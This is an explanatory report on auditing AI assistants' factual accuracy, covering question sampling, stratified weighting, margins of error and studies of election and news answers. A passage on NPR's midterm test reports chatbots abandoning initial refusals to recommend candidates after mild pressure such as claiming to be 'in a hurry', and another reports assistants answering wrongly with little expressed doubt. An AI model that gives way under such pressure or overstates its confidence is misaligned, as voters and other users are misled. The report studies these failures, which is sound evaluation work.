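Users can donate conversations by exporting their history from the product and giving it to researchers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and received 202,590 conversations. They recruited through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and two thirds of the donors were men. People who use AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Gemini do not appear in the data.

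Some donors also contributed far more conversations than others, with a median of 60 per person and a mean of 162. An auditor who picks conversations at random from such a collection will mostly get heavy users' questions. To give each person equal weight, the auditor can pick people first and then one conversation from each.

It is unclear how much willingness to donate distorts the sample. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared donors with non-donors and found that they used ChatGPT about equally often, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But both groups came from an already selected panel of established users, and people who chat equally often may still ask about different things.

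Privacy rules can introduce another bias. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek who had obtained copies of their data under EU law. Before putting any questions to assistants again, the study removed every conversation that an AI filter flagged as containing personal information. This protects the users, but it probably removes many questions about illness, debt or legal trouble, where a wrong answer can do the most harm.

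Auditors can check the answers that donors originally received instead of asking the questions again. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) does this with health conversations from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's panel. The results show what real people were told, but they can't show how good the current product is because some of the conversations date from 2022.

Forum posts are more useful for discovering kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum and warns that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. People also have more reason to post a bizarre answer than a correct one.

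Experts can write questions about dangerous situations that hardly appear in any log. Synthetic questions are cheap to produce and can cover very recent events. Suzgun and colleagues produced 2,100 of them from BBC reporting in six languages over 14 days in February 2026. Each had five possible answers, which made marking easy, but people who ask an assistant about the news don't usually supply a list of options.

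A general audit needs more than one source of questions. A sensible plan is to take most questions from real use, add expert-written questions on high-stakes subjects, and report results for the two sets separately.

### What people ask assistants

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined a representative sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them, and more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. A summary by United Nations University puts practical guidance at about 29% and reports that seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. The same three uses were still the most common in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), though requests involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages.

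The mix of questions people ask depends heavily on the product and device. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82–89% of chats with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Microsoft's office software, are for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that health was the leading topic on phones at every hour. An auditor who collects questions only from desktop users would therefore get too few about health.

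People in different countries also ask about different things. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found clusters of conversations about current affairs in Nigeria, religion in Nigeria and Pakistan, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. OpenAI's standard categories had hidden these differences. Translating one set of questions into many languages, as the EBU's broadcasters did, makes the answers easier to compare but misses what people in each country want to know.

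OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the share of messages on each topic, which auditors can use as weights. The data cover individual accounts up to September 2026 and exclude business accounts. OpenAI's documentation for an earlier release describes using software to sort a monthly sample of 100,000 messages from adults by topic.

The published topics are broad, however. "Seeking information" combines specific facts with recipes and shopping, while health advice comes under "practical guidance" along with tutoring and creative ideas. An auditor can use the figures to decide how much weight to give information-seeking as a whole, but not how much of that weight should go to news or voting. The auditor could estimate those shares from donated conversations and should publish the estimate, since others may want to change it.

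### Stratifying and weighting back

A purely random sample of real questions would contain few rare ones. Auditors can fix this by *stratifying*, which means dividing the questions into groups, usually by topic, language and stakes, and sampling each group separately. The overall error rate is still an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of real use.

Here is an invented audit with 200 questions in each of three strata:

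| Stratum | Share of use | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 80% | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| News | 15% | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Health, law and voting | 5% | 20 of 200 | 10% |

Dividing all 58 errors by 600 gives 9.7%, which is too high because the audit oversampled the harder questions. The weighted rate is 0.80 × 4% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 6.0%.

If *W*ₕ is a stratum's share of use, *p*ₕ its error rate and *n*ₕ its number of questions, the variance of the weighted rate is the sum over strata of

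*W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of that sum, which here is ±2.3 points. Sampling the strata in proportion to use would have reduced it to ±1.9, but the audit would then have had only 30 questions about health, law and voting, where errors are most dangerous. The margin for that stratum would have been about ±11 points, instead of ±4 with equal strata.

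Weighting by use also means that dangerous errors barely affect the average. The third stratum contributes only half a percentage point to the 6.0%, so doubling its error rate would raise the average to just 6.5%. The auditor should therefore publish the rate for each stratum as well as the average.

### What one answer per question misses

An assistant can answer the same question differently for many reasons, and an audit that asks once can't detect any of them.

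**Random output.** Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Thinking was among the least consistent systems when used in its app, where two runs agreed 90.9% of the time, compared with 96.5% through the developer interface. Adding a publicly circulated system prompt to the developer interface made the tested models about as inconsistent as the apps. Hidden instructions may therefore explain much of the inconsistency, though they didn't explain the gap in accuracy.

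An assistant's sources vary more than its conclusions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to two versions of ChatGPT and to the matching models through the developer interface, three times each. They then measured overlap, the number of items two answers shared divided by the number of different items in both. When GPT-5.4 answered the same question twice by the same route, the overlap in cited web pages was only 17–18%. For medical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests, it was about 62%. A rating of an assistant's sourcing therefore needs repeated answers more than a rating of its main claims does. (Pu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct.)

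People rarely phrase a question as an auditor would. An auditor can allow for this by writing several versions of each question, but these don't count as separate questions statistically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps all the paraphrases of a question together when calculating uncertainty.

An assistant's answers can vary with the day and location of the request. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) asked ChatGPT for three news articles from March 2025 in two batches on different days, and the stories mostly differed between batches. Repeating questions daily, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has done, would reveal such changes. Location matters when the right answer is local, as with voting rules, or when a search engine ranks pages differently by country. Wang and colleagues sent every request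 from the same network, so their figures don't capture variation by location.

**Account and memory.** ChatGPT can store facts about a user for later conversations, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found such memories for 65 of 80 people who donated their data. Auditors usually turn memory off to make their results repeatable. The results then apply to new users, but many users have a history. Testing a few accounts with realistic histories would show whether stored memories make much difference to accuracy.

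Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the developer interface's when both used GPT-5.3, but harder to read when both used GPT-5.4. So an auditor can't measure the difference between the two once and apply the same correction after a product update.

Whether auditors test through the app or the developer interface can also change which model looks better. On a test of social bias, Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the developer interface (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). In Pu and colleagues' study, the pages cited by ChatGPT and by the developer interface overlapped by 10.9%, well below the overlap within either. Some features are available only in the product. When Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's health mode, it activated for 42 of the 50 questions, and the other eight all concerned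 someone else's health.

Testing the product is slower than testing through the developer interface, but often feasible. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, collecting as many answers as the EBU's journalists rated would take a little over two days, far less time than checking them. If auditors use the developer interface for part of an audit of consumer products, companies may object, as Anthropic did to a test of Claude's answers about voting.

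### From answers to a margin of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, is the usual starting point for calculating uncertainty in tests of language models. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the auditor could have asked.

The EBU's headline figure works as an example. Its journalists found a significant issue in 45% of 2,709 answers. If every answer were independent, the standard error would be

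√(0.45 × 0.55 / 2,709) = 0.0096,

and the 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, or ±1.9 points.

But the answers aren't independent. The EBU asked only 30 questions and got about 90 answers to each, and answers to a hard question tend to go wrong together. The *design effect* measures how much this inflates the variance:

D = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0, answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and if ρ is 1, they always get the same label. If ρ is 0.05, D is 1 + 89.3 × 0.05, or about 5.5. The 2,709 answers then give about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the margin is multiplied by the square root of 5.5, which makes it ±4.4 points.

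| Questions | Answers per question | Design effect | Margin for 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 5.5 | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | 27 | 2.3 | ±2.8 points |
| 300 | 9 | 1.4 | ±2.2 points |
| 2,709 | 1 | 1.0 | ±1.9 points |

Spreading the same number of answers over 300 questions instead of 30 would have halved the margin of error, but the auditor would have had to research the right answers to 270 more questions.

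The ρ of 0.05 is an assumption. EBU published significant-issue rates, excluding sourcing, for the six questions with the most issues and the six with the fewest. Those 12 rates imply a ρ of roughly 0.03 to 0.07, depending on where the other 18 questions fall between them. This makes 0.05 plausible, but sourcing problems may cluster differently.

Correlations can be much higher in other tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Guang Qiu, 2026) reports a ρ of 0.74 between maths problems made from the same template and about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project. The standard deviation of the score across samples was 2.7 points when 100 maths problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. An auditor who pads a short list of questions with minor variations is likely to have the same problem.

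Qiu also shows that an auditor can estimate ρ in advance from a pilot or an earlier test. On the maths problems, the median increase in the standard deviation predicted from 15 pilot questions and their variants was a factor of 3.49, and the median measured increase was a factor of 3.52. Individual predictions were off by up to 16%. Planning from earlier data is especially helpful when an audit has few clusters, because its own results then contain little information about how much clusters differ.

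Answers in the EBU study were clustered by broadcaster as well as by question, because each broadcaster used its own journalists as judges. If answers from the same broadcaster also had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would rise to about 11.3 and the margin to ±6.3 points. Differences in strictness between journalists at the same broadcaster would widen the margin further. AI judges have the same problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Having the same judge mark more answers doesn't remove this error.

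The margin of error for a claim about news questions in general has to include the variation between questions, just as the margin for a claim about assistants in general had to include the variation between Wang and colleagues' nine tests. The EBU did not pick its questions at random, so even this wider margin doesn't cover any bias in the selection.

Small audits also need a different method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a reply to Miller, argues that the ordinary formula makes intervals too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals, which most statistical software can calculate, or Bayesian ones.

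### More questions or more repeats

With a fixed number of answers to check, new questions usually reduce the margin more than repeats do. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and two runs of the same question get the same label in 95% of cases, which is close to Wang and colleagues' average for apps. The correlation between runs is then

ρ = 1 − 0.05 / (2 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.72.

Asking 60 questions five times each produces 300 answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.72, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.72, or about 3.9, so the 300 answers estimate accuracy about as precisely as 77 answers to different questions. The auditor could instead ask most questions once and repeat a random subset to measure consistency.

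Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to zero through the developer interface as a way to avoid repeats, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can shift the average score.

Asking each question several times is more useful when comparing two similar models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when both models answered the same questions, random variation in their answers usually contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions did. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the uncertainty from random variation. The benefit may be smaller for assistants that use different search engines, because their errors probably have less in common.

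### Comparing assistants on the same questions

If two assistants answer the same questions, the auditor should compare them question by question. Hard questions tend to trouble both, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference between assistants A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the last term, the covariance, is larger the more often both fail on the same questions.

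Suppose A gets 45 of 300 questions wrong and B gets 30 wrong, a difference of 5 points. Treated as separate samples, they give a 95% interval from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the assistants might be equally accurate. Now suppose both were wrong on 20 of the questions, only A on 25 and only B on 10. The standard error of the difference depends on the 35 questions where exactly one was wrong:

√(25 + 10 − (25 − 10)² / 300) / 300 = 0.0195.

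The interval narrows to between 1.2 and 8.8 points, which is good evidence that B is more accurate. Readers can't repeat this calculation from the two totals, so the auditor should publish the result for every question.

Comparing more assistants makes a false alarm more likely. Four assistants make six pairs, and if all four were equally accurate, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. A simple correction divides the 5% by six, and the difference between A and B would then narrowly miss significance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and argues that rankings need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

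An auditor can use the same approach to calculate how many questions an audit needs. If one assistant is right and the other wrong on about 12% of questions, the auditor needs about 360 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in accuracy, and about 1,000 for a 3-point difference. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, also gives about 1,000 questions for a 3-point difference.

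### Rare but serious errors

If an audit finds no serious errors, the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of zero, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. That would mean the auditor is certain such errors never happen.

The *rule of three* gives a more sensible limit. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So an assistant with no serious errors in 300 answers could still make them 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without a serious error.

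Those answers also need to come from different questions. If the question alone determines whether a serious error occurs, asking 30 questions ten times each gives no more information than asking each once, so the limit is 3/30, or 10%.

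## Tests against official information on voting and public services

Election offices publish the last day to register to vote, so an auditor can ask an assistant for that date and check the answer against the official one. This requires less editorial judgement than rating an answer about the news. The possible harm is also clear, since a voter who trusts a wrong answer may miss the deadline or turn up without the right documents.

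The AI Democracy Projects (2024) ran one of the first large tests of this kind. Election officials and AI experts rated 130 answers from five models and judged about half inaccurate. Burke (2024), in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, reported for the Associated Press that four of the five models wrongly said that Nevadans can't register to vote on Election Day. Inaccuracy rates from 2026 are lower, but both the models and the marking rules have changed. For example, when the project later compared English and Spanish answers, it counted any answer with a broken link as inaccurate, according to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*.

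### The midterm test for Innovating for the Public Good

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test for the US midterms of 3 November 2026. By late October, its contractor, Dewey Digital, had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions were Google's autocomplete suggestions, used word for word, about 63 close races. They covered candidates' policies and chances as well as voting rules.

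Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Fewer than half of these, or 5.9% of the voting logistics answers, contained errors that could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all question types, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

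Error rates varied widely among the assistants. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%, and leaving out Claude and Copilot would have lowered the overall rate from 13.9% to about 8%. The average therefore depends heavily on which products the auditors included. It also isn't the error rate a typical voter would encounter, because people use some of the products more than others.

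The announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample or explain how the auditors counted refusals, which were common, when they calculated the 13.9% error rate. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the contractor asked four questions in both English and Spanish. The assistants refused, failed or gave no answer 14% of the time in English and 32% of the time in Spanish. If 14% of the October sample were also non-answers and the auditors left them in the denominator, the error rate among actual answers would be about 16%.

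### The dispute over Claude's interface

Anthropic objected to the result for Claude. McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* and asked the companies to respond. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, an Anthropic spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's responses through both the developer interface and the web and found them comparable.

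The objection is plausible. The instructions Anthropic adds to chats in its apps do not apply to the developer interface, and Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) mentions safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information. A wrong deadline does less damage if a link to the election office appears beside it.

An audit's results can depend heavily on which interface it tests. Before three German state elections in 2024, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch found that 45% to 60% of Gemini's answers through the developer interface were inaccurate. Ordinary users would have seen few of those errors, because Gemini blocked election questions very effectively in a browser. Wang and colleagues, however, found that assistants usually did slightly worse in their apps than through the developer interface, though they used general tests with web search mostly off.

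The nonprofit addressed the right question in its reply, but its comparison was internal, and "comparable" could mean that the error rates were similar or just that the answers looked alike. Publishing the paired answers, coded by the same rules, would let others judge. The comparison would also need about 180 answers by each route to tell an error rate of 33% from one of 20%, assuming the answers are independent and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is good enough. Anthropic could have run the same questions in its own app and published the results.

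Even if the two interfaces matched perfectly in early October, they might not have matched by the election. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would start answering questions about polling places and identification by state later that month. Most people who asked Claude about the election may have done so after that. In a one-week sample from before mid-October, Anthropic found that 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was over 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The one-in-three figure may therefore be fair for the version of Claude that the contractor tested but overstate how often voters saw errors in the last days of the campaign.

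### Ten states in two languages

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, ran a smaller test and described its methods in much more detail. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, in June 2026, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary ones about how to vote, which the researchers had checked with current and former election officials. The other five contained false or misleading claims about elections.

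Before coding, the researchers wrote out a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. A language model then compared each response with this key and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts assigned one of four codes:

| Code | Meaning | Share of English answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate, specific and clear | 71% |
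| 2 | Correct at its core, but incomplete or ambiguous | 16% |
| 3 | Outdated | 6% |
| 4 | Inaccurate in some other way | 6% |

De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the English answers, those with codes 3 and 4, could meaningfully mislead people and affect their ability to vote. But their definition of code 2 also covers answers that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline because a required step is missing. Some of the code 2 answers left out vital information, while others left out only useful details. The share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is therefore between 12% and 29%, a range that a separate label for severity would have narrowed.

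The 12% is close to the 13.9% that Innovating for the Public Good found, and both figures count outdated or wrong answers. The similarity is partly luck, because the products and questions differed so much. ISD also picked states with recent rule changes, litigation or past controversies, where mistakes are more likely than in the country as a whole.

The models again differed widely:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish |
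|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | over −20 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | −10 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | −14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | over −20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | over −20 points |

Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in each language, enough to show that the gap between the top two and the rest is real, but chance could explain the order within each group. Muse Spark's result is harder to compare because Meta offered no suitable developer interface, so the analysts had to question its chatbot by hand. They tested the other five models through developer interfaces, so Anthropic's objection applies here too. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that the consumer apps may have election safeguards their test missed.

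In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, 16 points lower than in English. Incomplete answers account for about two thirds of that drop, while outdated and inaccurate ones rose from 12% to 18%. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer only 42% of the time, 35 points less often than in English. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length doesn't explain the gap. Literal translation was part of the problem, as when a model confused polling places with county election offices.

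A failure to search may be another part. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (Reuters Institute, 2024) describes a similar problem. When asked how many members of the European Parliament voters would elect that year, ChatGPT gave the outgoing parliament's 705 instead of the correct 720 in Italian and German, apparently without going online. Its French and Spanish answers did not have this error.

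When a model did search, the number and type of its sources had little relation to whether its answer was right. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. An audit that scored assistants on how often they cite official pages would have given them very different scores. Michael Pomante of States United, an American pro-democracy group that ran its own test, complains that assistants often rely on crowdsourced websites instead of authoritative sources. The choice of sources matters to voters who want to verify an answer, but auditors should not use it as a measure of accuracy.

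ISD's answer key is stronger than its evidence that answers were coded reliably. Analysts independently reviewed 300 answers and compared their codes with the originals, but the methodology gives no agreement figure. They also rechecked 300 answers to the questions on which the English and Spanish codes differed most. If they corrected only those codes, this would tend to shrink the language gap, because some of the largest differences will have come from coding mistakes. This check is therefore unlikely to have produced the 16-point gap.

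### Rules that are too strict or too lax

Several of the errors in ISD's study came from rules that had changed. In Arizona, a voter whose signature officials can't match to their records has a few days after the election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day, but the law for the 2026 elections allowed five *calendar* days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November. A voter who relied on those models could have turned up the following Monday or Tuesday and been too late.

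Models often gave an outdated rule for Minnesota absentee ballots, under which the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness. A voter who follows the old rule will still cast a valid ballot, but one who can't find such a witness might give up.

The effect of an error can also depend on when the person asks. All six models claimed in at least one language that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. This does no harm to someone who reads it before mailing a ballot and takes care to write the date, but someone who has already mailed an undated one may wrongly believe that their vote is lost.

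ISD's code for outdated answers treats all of these alike. For any rule about what people must do, auditors could record whether the assistant made it laxer or stricter than it is. Lax versions lead people to break the rule unknowingly, while strict ones mostly cause extra trouble or put people off. Both errors can lose votes, but lax versions are more dangerous for someone who has decided to vote.

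### Full Fact's daily questions

The American tests asked about rules for a single election. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, also covers other public services. It is the first report of the charity's Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People annotated the answers using benchmark answers, which the charity published with the questions in an appendix.

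Full Fact scored the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The last covers whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation. Full Fact found many answers reliable, and none of the chatbots repeated the central false claims behind its more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, including after a policy or figure had changed. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to produce a coherent answer.

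Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers, but 22 questions give a rather imprecise picture of its accuracy on public services in general. (The Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark for models, has over 22,000 questions.) Repeating the questions helps auditors distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose a benefit rate goes up and an auditor asks two assistants about it on each of the next ten days. The first gives the old rate for five days and the new one from then on. The second switches between the two rates at random. Both are wrong half the time, and an auditor who asked only once might have got a right or wrong answer from either. The daily record shows that the first was slow to update and the second was unreliable, which are separate problems for the developer to fix. The difference also matters to users, since asking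 the second assistant again might reveal the error.

Auditors should compare each answer with the rule in force on the day it was given, and count a change of answer against the assistant only if the rule stayed the same. Scoring consistency alone would reward an assistant that gives the same outdated figure for ten weeks and penalize one that switches to the new figure on the day of the change.

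Full Fact also found that several models gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. A voter in Scotland, for instance, must show photo ID at a general election but not at an election for the Scottish Parliament. If a question doesn't mention a place, the auditor must decide which answers count as correct. A sensible codebook would accept an answer that sets out the differences or asks where the person lives. It could also accept the right rule for the user's location if the product has access to that location and the answer names it. ISD avoided the problem by naming the state in its questions and making its requests appear to come from there. This makes answers easier to mark but leaves out people who forget to mention where they live.

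### Voting advice has no answer key

In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested how four chatbots advised voters. It gave each chatbot the political views of invented voters and compared its party recommendations with the results from two established Dutch voting aids. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, whatever the voter's views.

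This is strong evidence of skewed advice, but the 56% isn't an error rate, because no authority publishes the correct party for a given voter. The voting aids provide a point of comparison, but their makers had to choose which issues to include and how to match answers to parties. A tilt can still be obvious without a correct answer for each voter. If an auditor invents equal numbers of voters to fit each of ten parties, any two parties should together come first about 20% of the time. An assistant could describe all ten programmes accurately and still favour two of them, or misstate a party's policy and still recommend the party that fits the voter.

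NPR's own test before the midterms also covered voting advice. According to McQue's story, NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York when questioning five chatbots. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was "in a hurry", all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

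Anthropic's figures lend the objection some support. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a week of September, or roughly one in fifty of those about elections. Such requests were much more common, though, for judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have less information. NPR's test shows that the refusals could fail under mild pressure, but not how often they fail in ordinary use or whether the facts in the lists were right.

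### Keeping the answer key correct

A reliable answer key for factual questions about voting takes more work than copying rules from a government website because, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out, registration deadlines, ballot procedures and polling places can differ by state, county or even precinct. An auditor who wants a manageable key will prefer statewide questions, but voters also need to know where their polling place is and whether it has moved.

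Official pages can also be wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for stale pages, outdated PDFs and material from past elections that is still online. If the auditor records that a false claim matched an official source, the election office can correct the page, which may help every assistant that uses it.

Each entry in the answer key should therefore give the place it applies to, the law or official page behind it, the date it was last checked and the dates the rule is in force. Arizona's calendar-day deadline covers only the election cycles from 2024 to 2026, so the answer that ISD marked as outdated could become correct again. In early 2026, Arizona also moved that year's primary from August to 21 July, so a key written the previous autumn would have contained the wrong date. When every assistant gives the same "wrong" answer, the auditor should recheck the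 key before counting the answer as an error. In Arizona and Pennsylvania, ISD traced the shared errors to changes in the law.

The result also depends on how many facts the answer key treats as essential. The longer the list, the fewer answers will count as complete, so ISD's 71% would have been higher with a shorter list for the same answers. The share of false or outdated answers doesn't depend on the list in this way, so it is safer to compare between audits.

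Even with a good answer key, an audit can miss errors if its questions are too direct. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can count a ballot without them by verifying the signature. When ISD asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. ISD also asked three broader questions about voting by mail. Of the 36 answers, nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. A voter who has never heard of the rule can only ask the broader kind of question, so auditors should include both kinds and report the results separately.

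## Tests built on recent news articles and known false claims

The news has no official answer key, but an auditor can still establish the right answer before asking a question. The auditor can ask about something in a published article, or take a claim that fact-checkers have already shown to be false and see whether the assistant repeats it. Marking is then much quicker than in the broadcasters' studies, where checking a single answer could take hours. Failure rates in these two kinds of test range from 0% to 94%, depending on the assistant and on what the auditor asked it to do.

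### Finding the source of an excerpt

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether eight assistants with web search could identify a news article from a passage of its text. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and copied a passage from each article. They used only passages for which Google returned the original among its first three results, so the task was easy for a search engine. They gave each assistant each of the 200 passages once and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link, which produced 1,600 answers.

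The researchers scored the article, publisher and link in each answer by hand. They also asked for the date but did not score it. An answer with all three details right was "correct", and one with some right and the rest missing was "correct but incomplete". An answer that mixed right and wrong details was "partially incorrect", and one with all three wrong or missing was "completely incorrect". Two more labels covered answers with no information and publishers that block the assistant's crawler.

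The assistants answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. Few of the answers expressed any doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled low confidence in only 15 answers and never declined. Copilot, by contrast, declined more often than it answered.

Broken links account for some of Grok 3's 94% error rate. It produced 154 links that led to error pages, in some cases after it had identified the right article, so the 94% probably includes answers that named the right article and publisher.

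The result is also harder to interpret because some publishers block the assistants. An assistant that can't read an article should say so, and the researchers expected this. But Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read, possibly from copies on other websites. ChatGPT had permission to read the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI, but identified only one of ten excerpts from it.

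Identifying an excerpt is very different from most of what people ask about the news. Someone who sees a screenshot of a quotation might want to know its source. But a person who asks what caused a flood can get a correct answer from any of dozens of articles, whereas the Tow Center accepted only one article for each excerpt. The researchers acknowledge that their design may not reflect typical use. Their results are good evidence about whether publishers got credit for their work in early 2025 and whether the assistants admitted failure, but poor evidence about how often assistants misinform people.

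### Questions written from the day's news

Assistants can also fail on ordinary questions about breaking news. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when Wired asked several assistants about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, some gave wildly inaccurate answers. But one event can't show how common such failures are. Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, ran a much broader test over two weeks in February 2026.

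Each day, software collected the top 15 articles from six BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions for each service, in that service's language, about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. It also wrote four wrong options for each question, such as a number close to the right one. Six systems then answered all 2,100 questions with web search on.

| System | Correct, all six languages | Correct, Hindi |
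|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 79.3% |

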